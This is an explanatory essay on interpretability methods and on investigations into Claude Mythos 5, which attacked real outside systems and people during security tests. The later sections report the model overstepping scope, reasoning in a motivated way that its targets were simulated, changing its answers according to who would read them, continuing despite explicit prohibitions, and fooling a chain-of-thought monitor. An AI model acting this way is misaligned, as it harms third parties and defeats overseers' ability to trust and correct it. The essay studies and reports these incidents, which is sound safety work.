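Neither neuron stands for one feature. For instance, if the first neuron is at −0.5, the active feature could be B or C. A later part of the network can compute how active a feature is by multiplying each neuron's activation by the feature's coordinate for that neuron and adding the results. When only A is active, this gives 1 for A, −0.5 for B and −0.5 for C. A threshold that turns negative numbers into zero then leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0.

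The readings become inaccurate when two features are active at once. If A and B are both fully active, their arrows add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The threshold removes C, but A and B appear at half strength. A weak feature can disappear. If A is at full strength and B at 0.4, the reading for B is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which the threshold turns into zero. If all three are fully active, the arrows cancel out, and the result is the same as when none is active.

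Superposition therefore works well only for features that rarely occur together. If each of the three features is active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 3 inputs in 10,000. A real network has far more than two neurons, so its arrows can be closer to right angles and interfere less.

A single neuron is harder to interpret than a memo because its value can mix several features, and a researcher needs the other neurons to separate them. In the hospital example, by contrast, each of the four memos described one change, even though none mentioned the overdose.

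### How a model adds 36 and 59

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, which works with features instead of neurons. The features are the units of a second network, which the researchers first train to imitate the original network's neurons. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, this second network has up to 30 million features, but its training penalizes it for using many at once, so on average only about 235 are active for each token (a word or piece of a word). Many features correspond to recognizable concepts, and the researchers label them by reading passages of text that activate them.

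For a single prompt, the researchers then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They draw these contributions as arrows in a graph. The full graph is too large to read, so they delete the weaker parts, which typically removes nine-tenths of the points and about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. Finally, they suppress or swap features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

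*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to a range of tasks, including the sum 36 + 59. Nobody had programmed Claude to add, and the researchers found that it works out the answer's approximate size and its last digit in parallel. On one path, features for numbers of roughly the right size lead to a feature for sums near 92. On another, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates one for sums ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

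Changing the features changed the answer, though not always as expected. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. If the same pattern had held when they suppressed the final 9, the model would have answered 92, from 6 + 6, but it answered 91. The researchers warn against reading much into such patterns.

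Better evidence comes from a text that contains no sum. The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in a list of scientific references, where the model has to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The journal's volumes count from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A label invented to fit one sum would be unlikely to predict this change.

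The researchers also asked the model how it had worked out 36 + 59. It answered that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph contains nothing like it. The researchers traced the model's answer to the sum in this longer conversation too and found the same features, which indicates that it had not switched methods. They think it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them separately, through the adjustment of its parameters.

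The model's account resembles those of the people who explained why they had preferred a photograph they had actually rejected. It is fluent, matches what a listener would expect, and came after the answer. Experiments show that the paths on the graph affect the answer, and there is no comparable evidence for the method the model described. However, the graph cannot prove that the model never carries a 1, because it leaves out much of the computation.

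### What circuit tracing misses

The addition example is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short, simple prompts, and people need a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of tens of words.

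Part of the problem is attention, which a language model uses to copy information from one position in a text to another. The graphs include the copied information but do not explain why the model copied from that position. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the model answered "B" because a feature for text after "(B)" was active on the correct option. Like the log of the telephone call in Victoria, the graph is accurate but omits what matters, which here is how the model picked out 1945.

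The imitation network also makes mistakes. In a test on a smaller model, it chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. The researchers correct for this by adding the missing amounts to the graph as "error nodes", which make the totals right but explain nothing. In one case, they asked Claude to write a program for stealing passwords, with the request spelled in a mix of capital and lowercase letters. Claude refused, but almost everything on the graph for the mixed-case words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal.

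An imitation can also reach the right result in the wrong way. To check for this, Ameisen's team compared the influence a graph predicts an earlier feature has on a later one with the effect of removing the earlier feature. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two orderings agreed perfectly. This is much better support than most arrows on an accident map have. But the imitation and the original diverged more as the researchers followed a change through more layers of the network, so a long chain of arrows is less reliable than a short one.

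These gaps are a serious problem for using circuit tracing to certify that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues caution that finding nothing suspicious is only modest evidence that a model is not dangerous, because the method could easily miss the relevant computation.

Since then, the method has become easier for outsiders to use. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for models whose parameters are public. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes a software library for the same purpose, tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such tools, reports that researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations have worked together to replicate and extend the original research. Independent checks make the findings more trustworthy but do not by themselves explain more of the computation.

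Researchers have also extended the graphs to cover attention. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), this work still did not find a way to separate computations that several parts of an attention layer carry out together. The paper proposes a different approach, without the imitation network.

### Splitting the parameters themselves

A network's parameters come in large tables of numbers, called matrices. Bushnaq's team splits each matrix W into a sum of much simpler ones:

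W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term in the sum measures how far the incoming activations point in one direction, v, and outputs a proportional amount in another direction, u. The sum can have more terms than the matrix has rows or columns. This matters because superposition can fit three features into two neurons.

There are endless ways to split a matrix, and most of them would reveal nothing. The researchers therefore train the components to meet four conditions:

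- Together, they add up to the network's actual parameters.
- As few of them as possible matter for any one input.
- For any input, someone could remove any combination of the components that do not matter, completely or partly, and the output would stay about the same.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

The condition about removing any combination of components rules out decompositions that match the network's output without explaining it. Suppose someone invented a separate component for every sentence in the training data, designed to produce the right output for that sentence alone. With everything else switched off, each component would reproduce the network's output for its sentence perfectly, but the collection would be a lookup table that revealed nothing about how the network works. The lookup table fails the condition because components that don't matter for a sentence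 should be harmless when some of them are left on, and here they would ruin the output.

Removing components one at a time is also not enough, as the three polluting factories show. Waste from any two was enough to kill the fish, so removing each factory on its own would show no effect from any of them. Under Bushnaq's condition, at least two of them must count as important.

Nobody can try every combination of thousands of components, so during training the researchers try random combinations and also have a program search for the most damaging one.

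They tested the method on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained themselves. They split 24 of its matrices, which gave about 10,000 components in use, and an average of 205 of these mattered for each token. Many had a recognizable role. For example, one responds to words for positions in time, such as "December", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but".

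The most interesting findings concern attention. An attention layer consists of several "heads", six in this model, each of which separately computes which earlier positions to copy from. Researchers have usually studied heads one at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues found that a pair of components causes several heads in this model's second layer to attend to the token just before the current one. When they removed the pair's contribution, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head where it had been substantial. One of these heads looks mostly at the previous token, and someone who studied only that head would probably have called it the "previous token head" and missed the other heads' part in the mechanism.

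The researchers also edited by hand a component that is active at the start of emoticons, changing its output so that the model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. This is a good sign that they understood the component's role. But they admit that they picked an easy case, and a standard retraining method with 947 examples achieved the change with fewer side effects.

The researchers' own measurements show how much is still unexplained. When they kept only the components that were supposed to matter, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 12 per cent of its training. A long enough search could also always find combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal changed the output drastically. Some of this may be harmless, since such a search can exploit random noise that would never matter in practice. The researchers do not know how well a good explanation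 needs to withstand this kind of search.

A short explanation can look better than it is. The team traced how the model closes an angle bracket after the text "< u , v" and found a circuit of 14 components that gave the right answer when all the others were switched off. But the circuit failed completely when the program chose which of the other components to leave partly on. For a slightly shorter text, a circuit selected to withstand this treatment had 162 components.

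The researchers call even their larger circuits incomplete explanations. A circuit diagram shows how strongly one component influenced another on a particular input, but not the rule that connects them, so nobody could use the diagram alone to calculate the model's output, or what the output would have been for a different input. The method would also have to scale up to reach the models of 9 to 12 billion parameters mentioned at the start, which are more than a hundred times larger than this one.

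### Circuits that explain only the right answers

People usually investigate a decision because something went wrong. A circuit that explains how a model succeeds may not help them much, as Zhang, Geng and colleagues found in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) when they tested published circuits on a model's mistakes.

Their main example is a simple task for GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model reads a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom gave a bone to" and has to choose Anna over Tom. In 2023, researchers had identified a circuit for this task by hand, made up of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Others had developed automatic methods for finding circuits. Zhang's team switched off everything outside each circuit by replacing its activations with averages, then compared the circuit's choices with the full model's.

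The circuits agreed with the model on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of those it got wrong. On the rest of the prompts the model got wrong, the circuits gave the right answer.

An average would hide this almost completely. The model made only 884 errors on 100,000 test prompts, so a rule that always chose the right name would agree with it more than 99 per cent of the time but explain none of its errors.

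Part of the gap may arise because errors tend to be close calls, which a small inaccuracy in a circuit might reverse. On some other tasks, much of the gap disappeared when the researchers compared the errors with correct answers that had been equally close. But on the naming task, a gap remained for every circuit they tested. Not every circuit does worse on errors. On a task about completing the documentation of computer code, one circuit reproduced 69.4 per cent of the errors and 65.6 per cent of the correct answers.

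The automatic methods may also see too few errors to learn from. When the team gave errors half of the total weight in one such method, the average share of errors that the circuits reproduced rose from 9.3 to only 37.0 per cent, and agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent.

The team had more success with the circuit from 2023. They searched for omitted attention heads that would reproduce the errors and added 63 of them, each at a specific position in the sentence. On new data with 225 errors, the original circuit reproduced 14.2 per cent and the enlarged one 75.1 per cent. Agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Adding comparable heads at random reproduced at most 41.3 per cent of the errors, so the circuit's larger size alone does not explain the improvement.

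The restored parts also help explain some of the model's errors. The object in the sentence should not affect who receives it. But when the researchers replaced the information that the added heads took from an object such as "bone" with information from "snack", the enlarged circuit switched to the right name in 107 of the 137 newly explained errors. The original circuit had left out this influence, presumably because it contributes little to correct answers. The researchers do not know what about these objects misleads the model.

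A chart of General Motors' committees would have a similar weakness. It would include the group that was supposed to notice when one part of a car affected another, and it might explain the problems that group caught, but not why the group missed the problem with the switch.

Zhang and colleagues examined only one circuit in this much detail, and their larger results cover a limited set of tasks. They also regard reproducing errors as a necessary but not sufficient test, because a circuit could make the same mistake for a different reason.

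### Turning activations into sentences

Circuits take trained people hours to read. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduced a tool that describes activations in ordinary English. The tool uses three copies of a language model. The first is the model under study. The second receives an activation from the first (here, a whole list of numbers) and writes a short text. The third receives only this text and tries to recreate the numbers. The researchers train the second and third copies together, rewarding them when the recreated numbers are close to the originals.

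The idea is that if another model can rebuild the activation from a text, the text must contain most of the information in the activation. However, this procedure doesn't directly check whether the text is true.

The researchers tested whether the texts are useful with an auditing game. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a single hidden motivation that caused dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe, and auditors had to work out the motivation. Auditors with the new tool succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time without seeing the data that had produced the motivation, while those without the tool succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other tools for studying the model's internals.

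The success rate was therefore at least four times as high. But the auditors still failed at least 85 per cent of the time, even though the model had a hidden motivation planted for them to find. An auditor of an ordinary model would not know whether there was anything to look for.

The tool's best-known weakness is that it invents details. In one example, the tool's text referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in what the model had read. Such a mistake is easy to catch by checking the transcript, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch because there is no transcript of that reasoning. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many of the tool's texts and try to confirm them by other methods before relying on them.

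This caution matters for one of their more striking results. During a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the texts suggested 16 per cent of the time that the model recognized a test, although it never wrote this itself. The figure was 26 per cent on a set of standard programming problems and below 1 per cent in real conversations with users who had agreed to share their data. If the tool tended to write about tests whatever its input, it should have done so in real conversations too, so pure invention is unlikely. But tests also differ from conversations in subject and style, and the tool may sometimes have responded to those differences without the model having represented the situation as a test.

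The tool's explanations can sometimes be checked against outside evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in other languages. The tool helped researchers find the training data responsible, and that data confirmed what the tool's text had only suggested. Following such leads everywhere would take a lot of computation, because the tool writes hundreds of tokens for each activation it describes. Anthropic considers it impractical to run the tool on every token of a long transcript.

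### How complete does an explanation need to be?

No figure exists for the percentage of a network that researchers can now explain. Lindsey's team counted prompts, Bushnaq's measured how well a reduced model predicts text, and Zhang's counted matching errors. A method could do well on one of these measures and badly on another, as the circuits for the naming task did. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for judging such claims, which the field has lacked.

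Their survey describes an "interpretability gap" between what AI models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow. They are also unsure whether current methods can deal with failures that behavioural tests handle badly, such as a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. They list false confidence based on a partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability research.

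Researchers disagree about what to aim for. The survey distinguishes an "ambitious" approach, which seeks a complete account of a network's mechanisms, from a "pragmatic" one, which concentrates on specific safety tasks. Bushnaq's team leans towards the ambitious approach and sets such strict conditions because it wants explanations of single outputs that eventually add up to an explanation of the whole network. An auditor who uses Anthropic's texts to look for a hidden motivation can work with a much less complete explanation, provided there is some way to check what the auditor infers from them.

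How much of the computation needs explaining depends on the question. To show that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, researchers would need a nearly complete account, which none of these methods provides. An investigator explaining a single harmful output may only need to find one influence that mattered and confirm it by changing that influence and running the model again.

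## What did investigators learn by re-running an AI model's harmful decision?

In 2026, two groups of investigators were able to re-run an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, after it had taken harmful actions against real outside systems and people during security tests. One incident happened in a test for Anthropic. The model had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. The other happened in July at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that had allowed internet access on purpose.

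Both groups had transcripts that included the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. The transcripts seemed to explain the harmful decision, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation.

### The explanation Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic at first accepted what the model had written. On 30 July it reported that its incidents were closer to operational failures, and that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. This was plausible, given the false statement in the instructions, but it also suited Anthropic because it put most of the blame on a configuration error. Five days later AISI was more careful about its own incident, and was not yet sure to what extent the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples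 of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

Anthropic withdrew its explanation on 9 September. It wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. After more work, it concluded that the model had been reckless and that its reasoning had been biased towards conclusions that let it continue. Anthropic did not call the stated belief a lie, and it found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of reasoning dishonestly.

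The July explanation was weak in the same way as many official rationales: it came from the party whose conduct was in question, and nobody had tested whether that conduct depended on the reason it gave.

### Reading and questioning

Anthropic's researchers used four methods. They began by reading the chain of thought more closely and comparing it with the results of the model's actions. The model treated 72 per cent of these results as part of a simulation and did not consider whether another 27 per cent were real. It clearly recognized signs of the real internet in only three cases, about 1 per cent. In one of them it wrote that something "smells like the REAL internet", but at the next step it was fairly confident that it was in a simulation.

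The researchers also showed each result on its own to separate instances of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of them to be evidence of a real system. So the model could read the evidence correctly. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the separate instances had to answer the question directly and hadn't seen the earlier context, including the false statement that there was no internet. A model that has been told this can reasonably give less weight to signs of a real system. But it is harder to excuse the model for never systematically testing whether the internet was real.

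Models do not write down everything that affects their behaviour, so reading the transcript could not show investigators everything. In the second method, they cut the transcript off at some point, inserted a question and looked at how the model answered. Soon after the model committed to its harmful plan, as many as 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. Within about 200 further actions, the figure had fallen to around 15 per cent, and later it was close to zero for a long stretch.

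The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when the researchers described the question as a private note, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was carrying on. It retreated to insisting that everything was simulated in 56 per cent of these cases, and stopped or did less in only 7 per cent. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then lowered the figure to 2 per cent or less when challenged.

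Small changes in the wording of the questions changed the model's answers. Anthropic points out that contradictory answers cannot all be honest reports of what the model believed. But questioning the model cannot show which answer, if any, is honest.

### Changing the evidence

In the third method, resampling, researchers re-run the model from a chosen point in the transcript, often after editing the evidence given to it, and see whether its behavior changes. This method does not require trusting the model's account.

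Investigators re-ran the decision from a point just before the model committed to its plan. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. Yet it went ahead in about 45 per cent of runs with or without those signs. Adding signs of a simulation also made no clear difference to its actions. If the model had acted only because it was confident it was in a simulation, weakening that confidence should have made it act less often.

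A model that writes that its target "might" be real could still consider a simulation more likely, so the researchers tried to remove any doubt by adding a line that identified the target as a live host on the public internet. The model then never continued by its original route, although in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The July explanation was therefore partly right. The model held back when the target was unquestionably real, but a slight possibility of a simulation was enough for it to continue.

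The researchers also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and its effect depended on timing. The model stopped in 90 per cent of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55 per cent when one step of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40 per cent when three steps did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that the model continued largely because it had already started, and that this also affected how it interpreted new evidence.

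Resampling can also show that similar-looking incidents have different causes. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it correctly described as real. Adding more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. The model touched the company's system in about 69 per cent of runs, but this fell to 23 per cent after a notice prohibiting access was added to the system, and to zero with a firmer note in the instructions. Opus 4.7 had apparently assumed that it had permission, so reminding it that its target was real would not have fixed the problem.

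A single transcript can also make a model's judgment look better than it is. In a third incident, an internal research model recognized the name of a real company and stopped its attack. When researchers re-ran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs. It never stopped when the name was fictitious, so the name did matter, but the recorded outcome was mostly luck. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, the model would have had about a 43 per cent chance of stopping within a hundred actions. But if it tended to make the same choice every time, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

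### Weak signals in the activations

Fourth, the researchers looked for mismatches between the model's text and its activations. They used the tool that describes activations in English and a simpler one that scores how closely an activation matches a given word. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of these, or 19 per cent, the English descriptions suggested that the environment was real. The simpler tool detected words of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar text.

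These differences are small, and the first tool is known for inventing details. Some of its descriptions of the model's answers included the damning-sounding phrase "building a justification for continuing", but this may only describe the text, since the model was then writing an argument for why its environment was simulated. Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive on their own. They fit the other evidence but cannot show that the model secretly knew the truth.

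The model's stated reasons would have misled Anthropic's monitoring. An AI monitor that reviewed the Mythos 5 transcript flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because it concluded from the chain of thought that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

### The British experiments

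AISI's researchers ran similar experiments on their own incident. A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the model periodically works from a summary of its work so far. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) added up to 16 clarifications to one of these summaries, for instance that the person the model was targeting was real and had nothing to do with the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access made up the responses to its actions. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person.

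With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section that told it outright not to attack, and it continued in three of 25. (They counted preparing an attack as continuing, so not every run ended in an attempt.)

The researchers also asked the model whether the person was real, and collected 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument from its answers. Mythos 5 sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign of an artificial world, although Anthropic had released it in June 2026. It also argued that responsible organizers would never let it attack an outsider, so the person must belong to the exercise. This already assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the situation was simulated.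 Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability probably does not explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, which is close to what Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

Like Mythos 5, five other models, including two from OpenAI, frequently continued while answering that a real person would be harmed. But when investigators asked simply whether the person was real, only Mythos 5 and two other Claude models still showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on which question is asked.

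### Where the two investigations agree and differ

Both groups found that clearer evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did, and that its answers moved towards the simulation story as its attack went on. Their findings are not fully independent, because the groups discussed them with each other and both relied on AI models to grade the results. Anthropic and AISI have given METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, access to conduct its own review.

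Anthropic and AISI got different results from their plainest warnings. In Anthropic's experiment, one unambiguous line always stopped the model from taking the original route, whereas in a few of AISI's runs the model continued despite an explicit prohibition. The momentum effect may explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest output and followed the model for only a few turns, while AISI put its warning in a summary and followed the model for up to 50. The incidents were also different, so this is only a guess.

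In October, Anthropic published a separate assessment of the British incident, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". That phrase refers to how the model treated people outside the test, so it does not settle whether the model's reasoning about the simulation was sincere.

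XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the main disagreement is over whether newer models behave better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they are aware of being tested. Anthropic's September assessment had suggested that training was responsible. Järviniemi and colleagues are unwilling to conclude this, because the newer Claude models recognized much more often that someone was testing whether they act as intended. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs.

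Each group also built new simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, and AISI counted runs in which the model attempted the last step of an attack:

| Model | Anthropic's scenarios | AISI's scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 is the worst in both sets of figures, but the two sets give enormously different rates for the newer models. This is partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of action and its automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. Neither set is a good estimate of how often these models would do harm in ordinary use.

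A deeper problem with replicas is that a model in one is right when it writes that its surroundings are simulated. In Anthropic's scenarios, the newer models did serious harm only after writing this, so it is unclear whether they would have done the same to real people. Even re-running the original transcript does not exactly recreate the event. AISI had replaced misleading words such as "persona" in the summary before any of its experiments. Anthropic's re-runs started partway through the transcript, so the model may partly have been continuing conduct it could already see there. Comparing edited and unedited versions of the same transcript is more reliable, because both versions share most of these flaws.

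### The search through the training

Resampling can show which changes to a situation alter a model's behavior, but not why training produced that behavior. Anthropic looked for a cause in the training and did not find a single one.

Anthropic's classifier found mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes early in the final stage of training and 2.0 per cent late in that stage. We would expect the rate to rise if training had been rewarding the habit. In about 0.025 per cent of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website or application was fake. In many of these episodes, a flaw in the task had made the intended solution unavailable. The model was right that these settings were simulated, and Anthropic suggests that so much practice in simulations may bias its models towards assuming they are in one whenever they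 are unsure.

The most informative lead was Anthropic's decision to release a version of Mythos 5 trained without certain tasks its staff had prepared. These tasks were impossible to complete, and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Staff had trained one version with the tasks and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake that likely contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

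To check this, the researchers took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it with a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the copy's median score fell from 6 to 2. The released Mythos 5, trained without the extra tasks, scored 4. The extra tasks evidently help, but leaving them out cannot have created the bias, because it was there before the two versions diverged and fell even without the extra tasks.

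Biased reasoning may not fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour either. The older Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5 on the same scale, yet it took severely harmful actions in only 21 per cent of Anthropic's simulated runs, about a quarter of Mythos 5's rate. Something else must have made Mythos 5 much more likely to act on its bad arguments, and Anthropic has not established what.

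## Is a neural network easier to explain than an organization?

Anyone with a neural network's files can copy its whole state, run the same decision again, and alter any part to see what changes. This allowed Anthropic's researchers to find out what would have stopped one of Mythos 5's attacks. Anton Valukas could not rerun the meetings at General Motors, so he could not find out what would have changed the outcome of any of them.

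### Copying, repeating and altering

A model with 12 billion parameters takes up about 24 gigabytes if each parameter uses two bytes, so it fits on a cheap memory stick. The model's files, the input and a log of its random choices contain nearly everything that determined an output. The 41 million documents collected for Valukas's investigation of General Motors left out whatever employees thought, forgot or said in corridors.

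However, a complete record is not an explanation. Someone who read one parameter per second, day and night, would need about 380 years to get through the 12 billion, and would probably understand the model no better afterwards. Parts of the record can also be lost, since companies retire models and some agents can rewrite their own instructions without saving the old version.

Researchers can re-run a model's decision many times to see how often the model would make it, which they can't learn from a single transcript. But the re-runs may differ from the original event, partly because the outside world can't be re-run. If an agent wrote to a stranger, for example, researchers have to simulate the stranger's reply.

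Researchers can run a crude kind of repeated test on organizations. They have sent employers pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compared the replies. This can reveal a tendency across many employers, but nobody can show the same manager the same application twice and get a fresh decision each time.

Altering one part of a network can mislead researchers if other parts compensate. Suppose part A adds 5 points to the score for an answer, and part B makes up any shortfall below 5. In the original run, B adds nothing. If a researcher removes A, B adds 5 points, the score stays the same, and A seems not to matter. The researcher can detect A's contribution by removing A while holding B at its original value of zero, which makes the score fall to zero.

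No investigator could keep the rest of a company unchanged in this way. If General Motors had abolished a safety committee to see what happened, the engineers who relied on it would have noticed and might have started checking more carefully themselves.

Barkett and colleagues write that an O-ring's failure is more legible than an AI system's. People can inspect the ring, measure the erosion and reconstruct the causal chain, whereas with an AI system it is often unclear whether odd behaviour is an anomaly. Researchers can measure an activation more exactly than a burnt ring, but they have no design to compare it with, as NASA had for the ring.

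But the remark compares an AI system with only one part of the shuttle, the O-ring. NASA's reviews were also part of the failure, and they were much harder to understand than the ring. It took a presidential commission to compare the flights that had O-ring damage with those that didn't.

### What people can tell an investigator

An organization is made up of people, who share concepts with investigators and write in ordinary language. Investigators could understand Roger Boisjoly's warning that people could die without the second network that researchers sometimes train to interpret a neural network. But people can still misunderstand each other when they use the same words, as William Rogers and Lawrence Mulloy did over what it meant to "address" a launch constraint. They can also misapply a word they all understand, as people at General Motors did when they called a stalled car an "inconvenience".

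People can also say what they did not know. Valukas learned that the engineers had not understood how the switch affected the airbags. They could hardly have recorded this at the time, because they were unaware of it. A witness can report this kind of ignorance only after learning the missing fact, and by then may have a reason to claim ignorance. Models also answer questions, and Mythos 5's answers changed depending on their supposed reader. Human witnesses probably adjust their answers in the same way, but an investigator can't check this by repeating an interview, because the witness will remember the first one.

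Much of what people know is never written down. Barkett and colleagues describe the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. Its operators had got used to handling small anomalies without reporting or analysing them. When a relief valve stuck open, they faced contradictory readings and could not work out what was happening inside the reactor. What people did had come to differ so much from the written procedures that the procedures would have been a poor guide to how the plant worked.

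Somebody designed at least part of an organization's structure, which gives an investigator a place to start. But General Motors had designed a committee to notice when one system affected another, and it missed the effect on the airbags. Parts of a structure can also develop without a designer, as Edwin Hutchins saw when a ship's crew arrived at a working arrangement that nobody had planned. Neural networks are partly designed too. Engineers choose the number of layers and how they connect, but training sets the parameters.

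Theory about organizations is also older and more mature than anything in interpretability research. Barkett and colleagues begin their account with Robert Merton, who observed in 1936 that purposeful action regularly has unintended consequences. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalized deviance in all five industries it covered.

These theories, however, fit accidents rather easily. Three Mile Island is the standard example for a different theory, which holds that serious accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. Barkett and colleagues call their own reading complementary to that theory. They may be right, but an accident that fits both theories doesn't help us choose between them. Methods built on theory don't guarantee agreement either, since the analysts using AcciMap drew different arrows a month later.

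### Should algorithms have to explain more than people?

Scholars have debated a closely related question, mostly comparing algorithms with individual people. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, argue that algorithms can be easier to examine than people. They concede that reading an algorithm's code is not enough to determine what it will do, and that one has to run it. But they focus on proving discrimination, for instance when a company hires fewer women than men. A manager who rejected a woman may lie about the reason or not know it. If an algorithm rejected her, an investigator can change one fact about her and see whether the decision changes. The investigator can also check which data the developers used and what outcome they told the algorithm to predict.

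Kleinberg and colleagues say this would require new rules. Companies would have to store the training data and whatever else went into the model, and let investigators experiment with them. Without these rules, they warn, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

Their argument works best for the programs they have in mind, which score candidates on one outcome, such as the revenue a salesperson will bring in. An investigator can ask whether it was reasonable to predict that outcome. A large language model goes through several stages of training with many aims, and even with full access, Anthropic could not trace Mythos 5's habits to any single training choice.

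In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues object to holding algorithms to a higher standard than people. They point out that a loan officer can give reasons without revealing the mental process behind the decision, which may have depended on a few seconds' impression of the applicant's clothes. They support a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, but they want the explanation to refer to beliefs, aims and reasons, as people's explanations to each other do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour the "intentional stance". A list of a network's internal settings would be too technical to justify a decision to the person it affects.

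The choice-blindness experiments support Zerilli and colleagues' doubts about the reasons people give for their decisions. Their claim that decisions by committees, juries and courts have basically the same form as personal ones is less convincing. Each of the three managers who voted on a recall had consistent beliefs, but the answers that won a majority contradicted each other. Explaining the decision by what "the company believed" would misdescribe all three managers and the vote.

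Bonezzi and colleagues also think it may harm society to demand more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate people whom we only imagine we understand. The British Psychological Society replied that this depends on clear evidence that the algorithms are more accurate.

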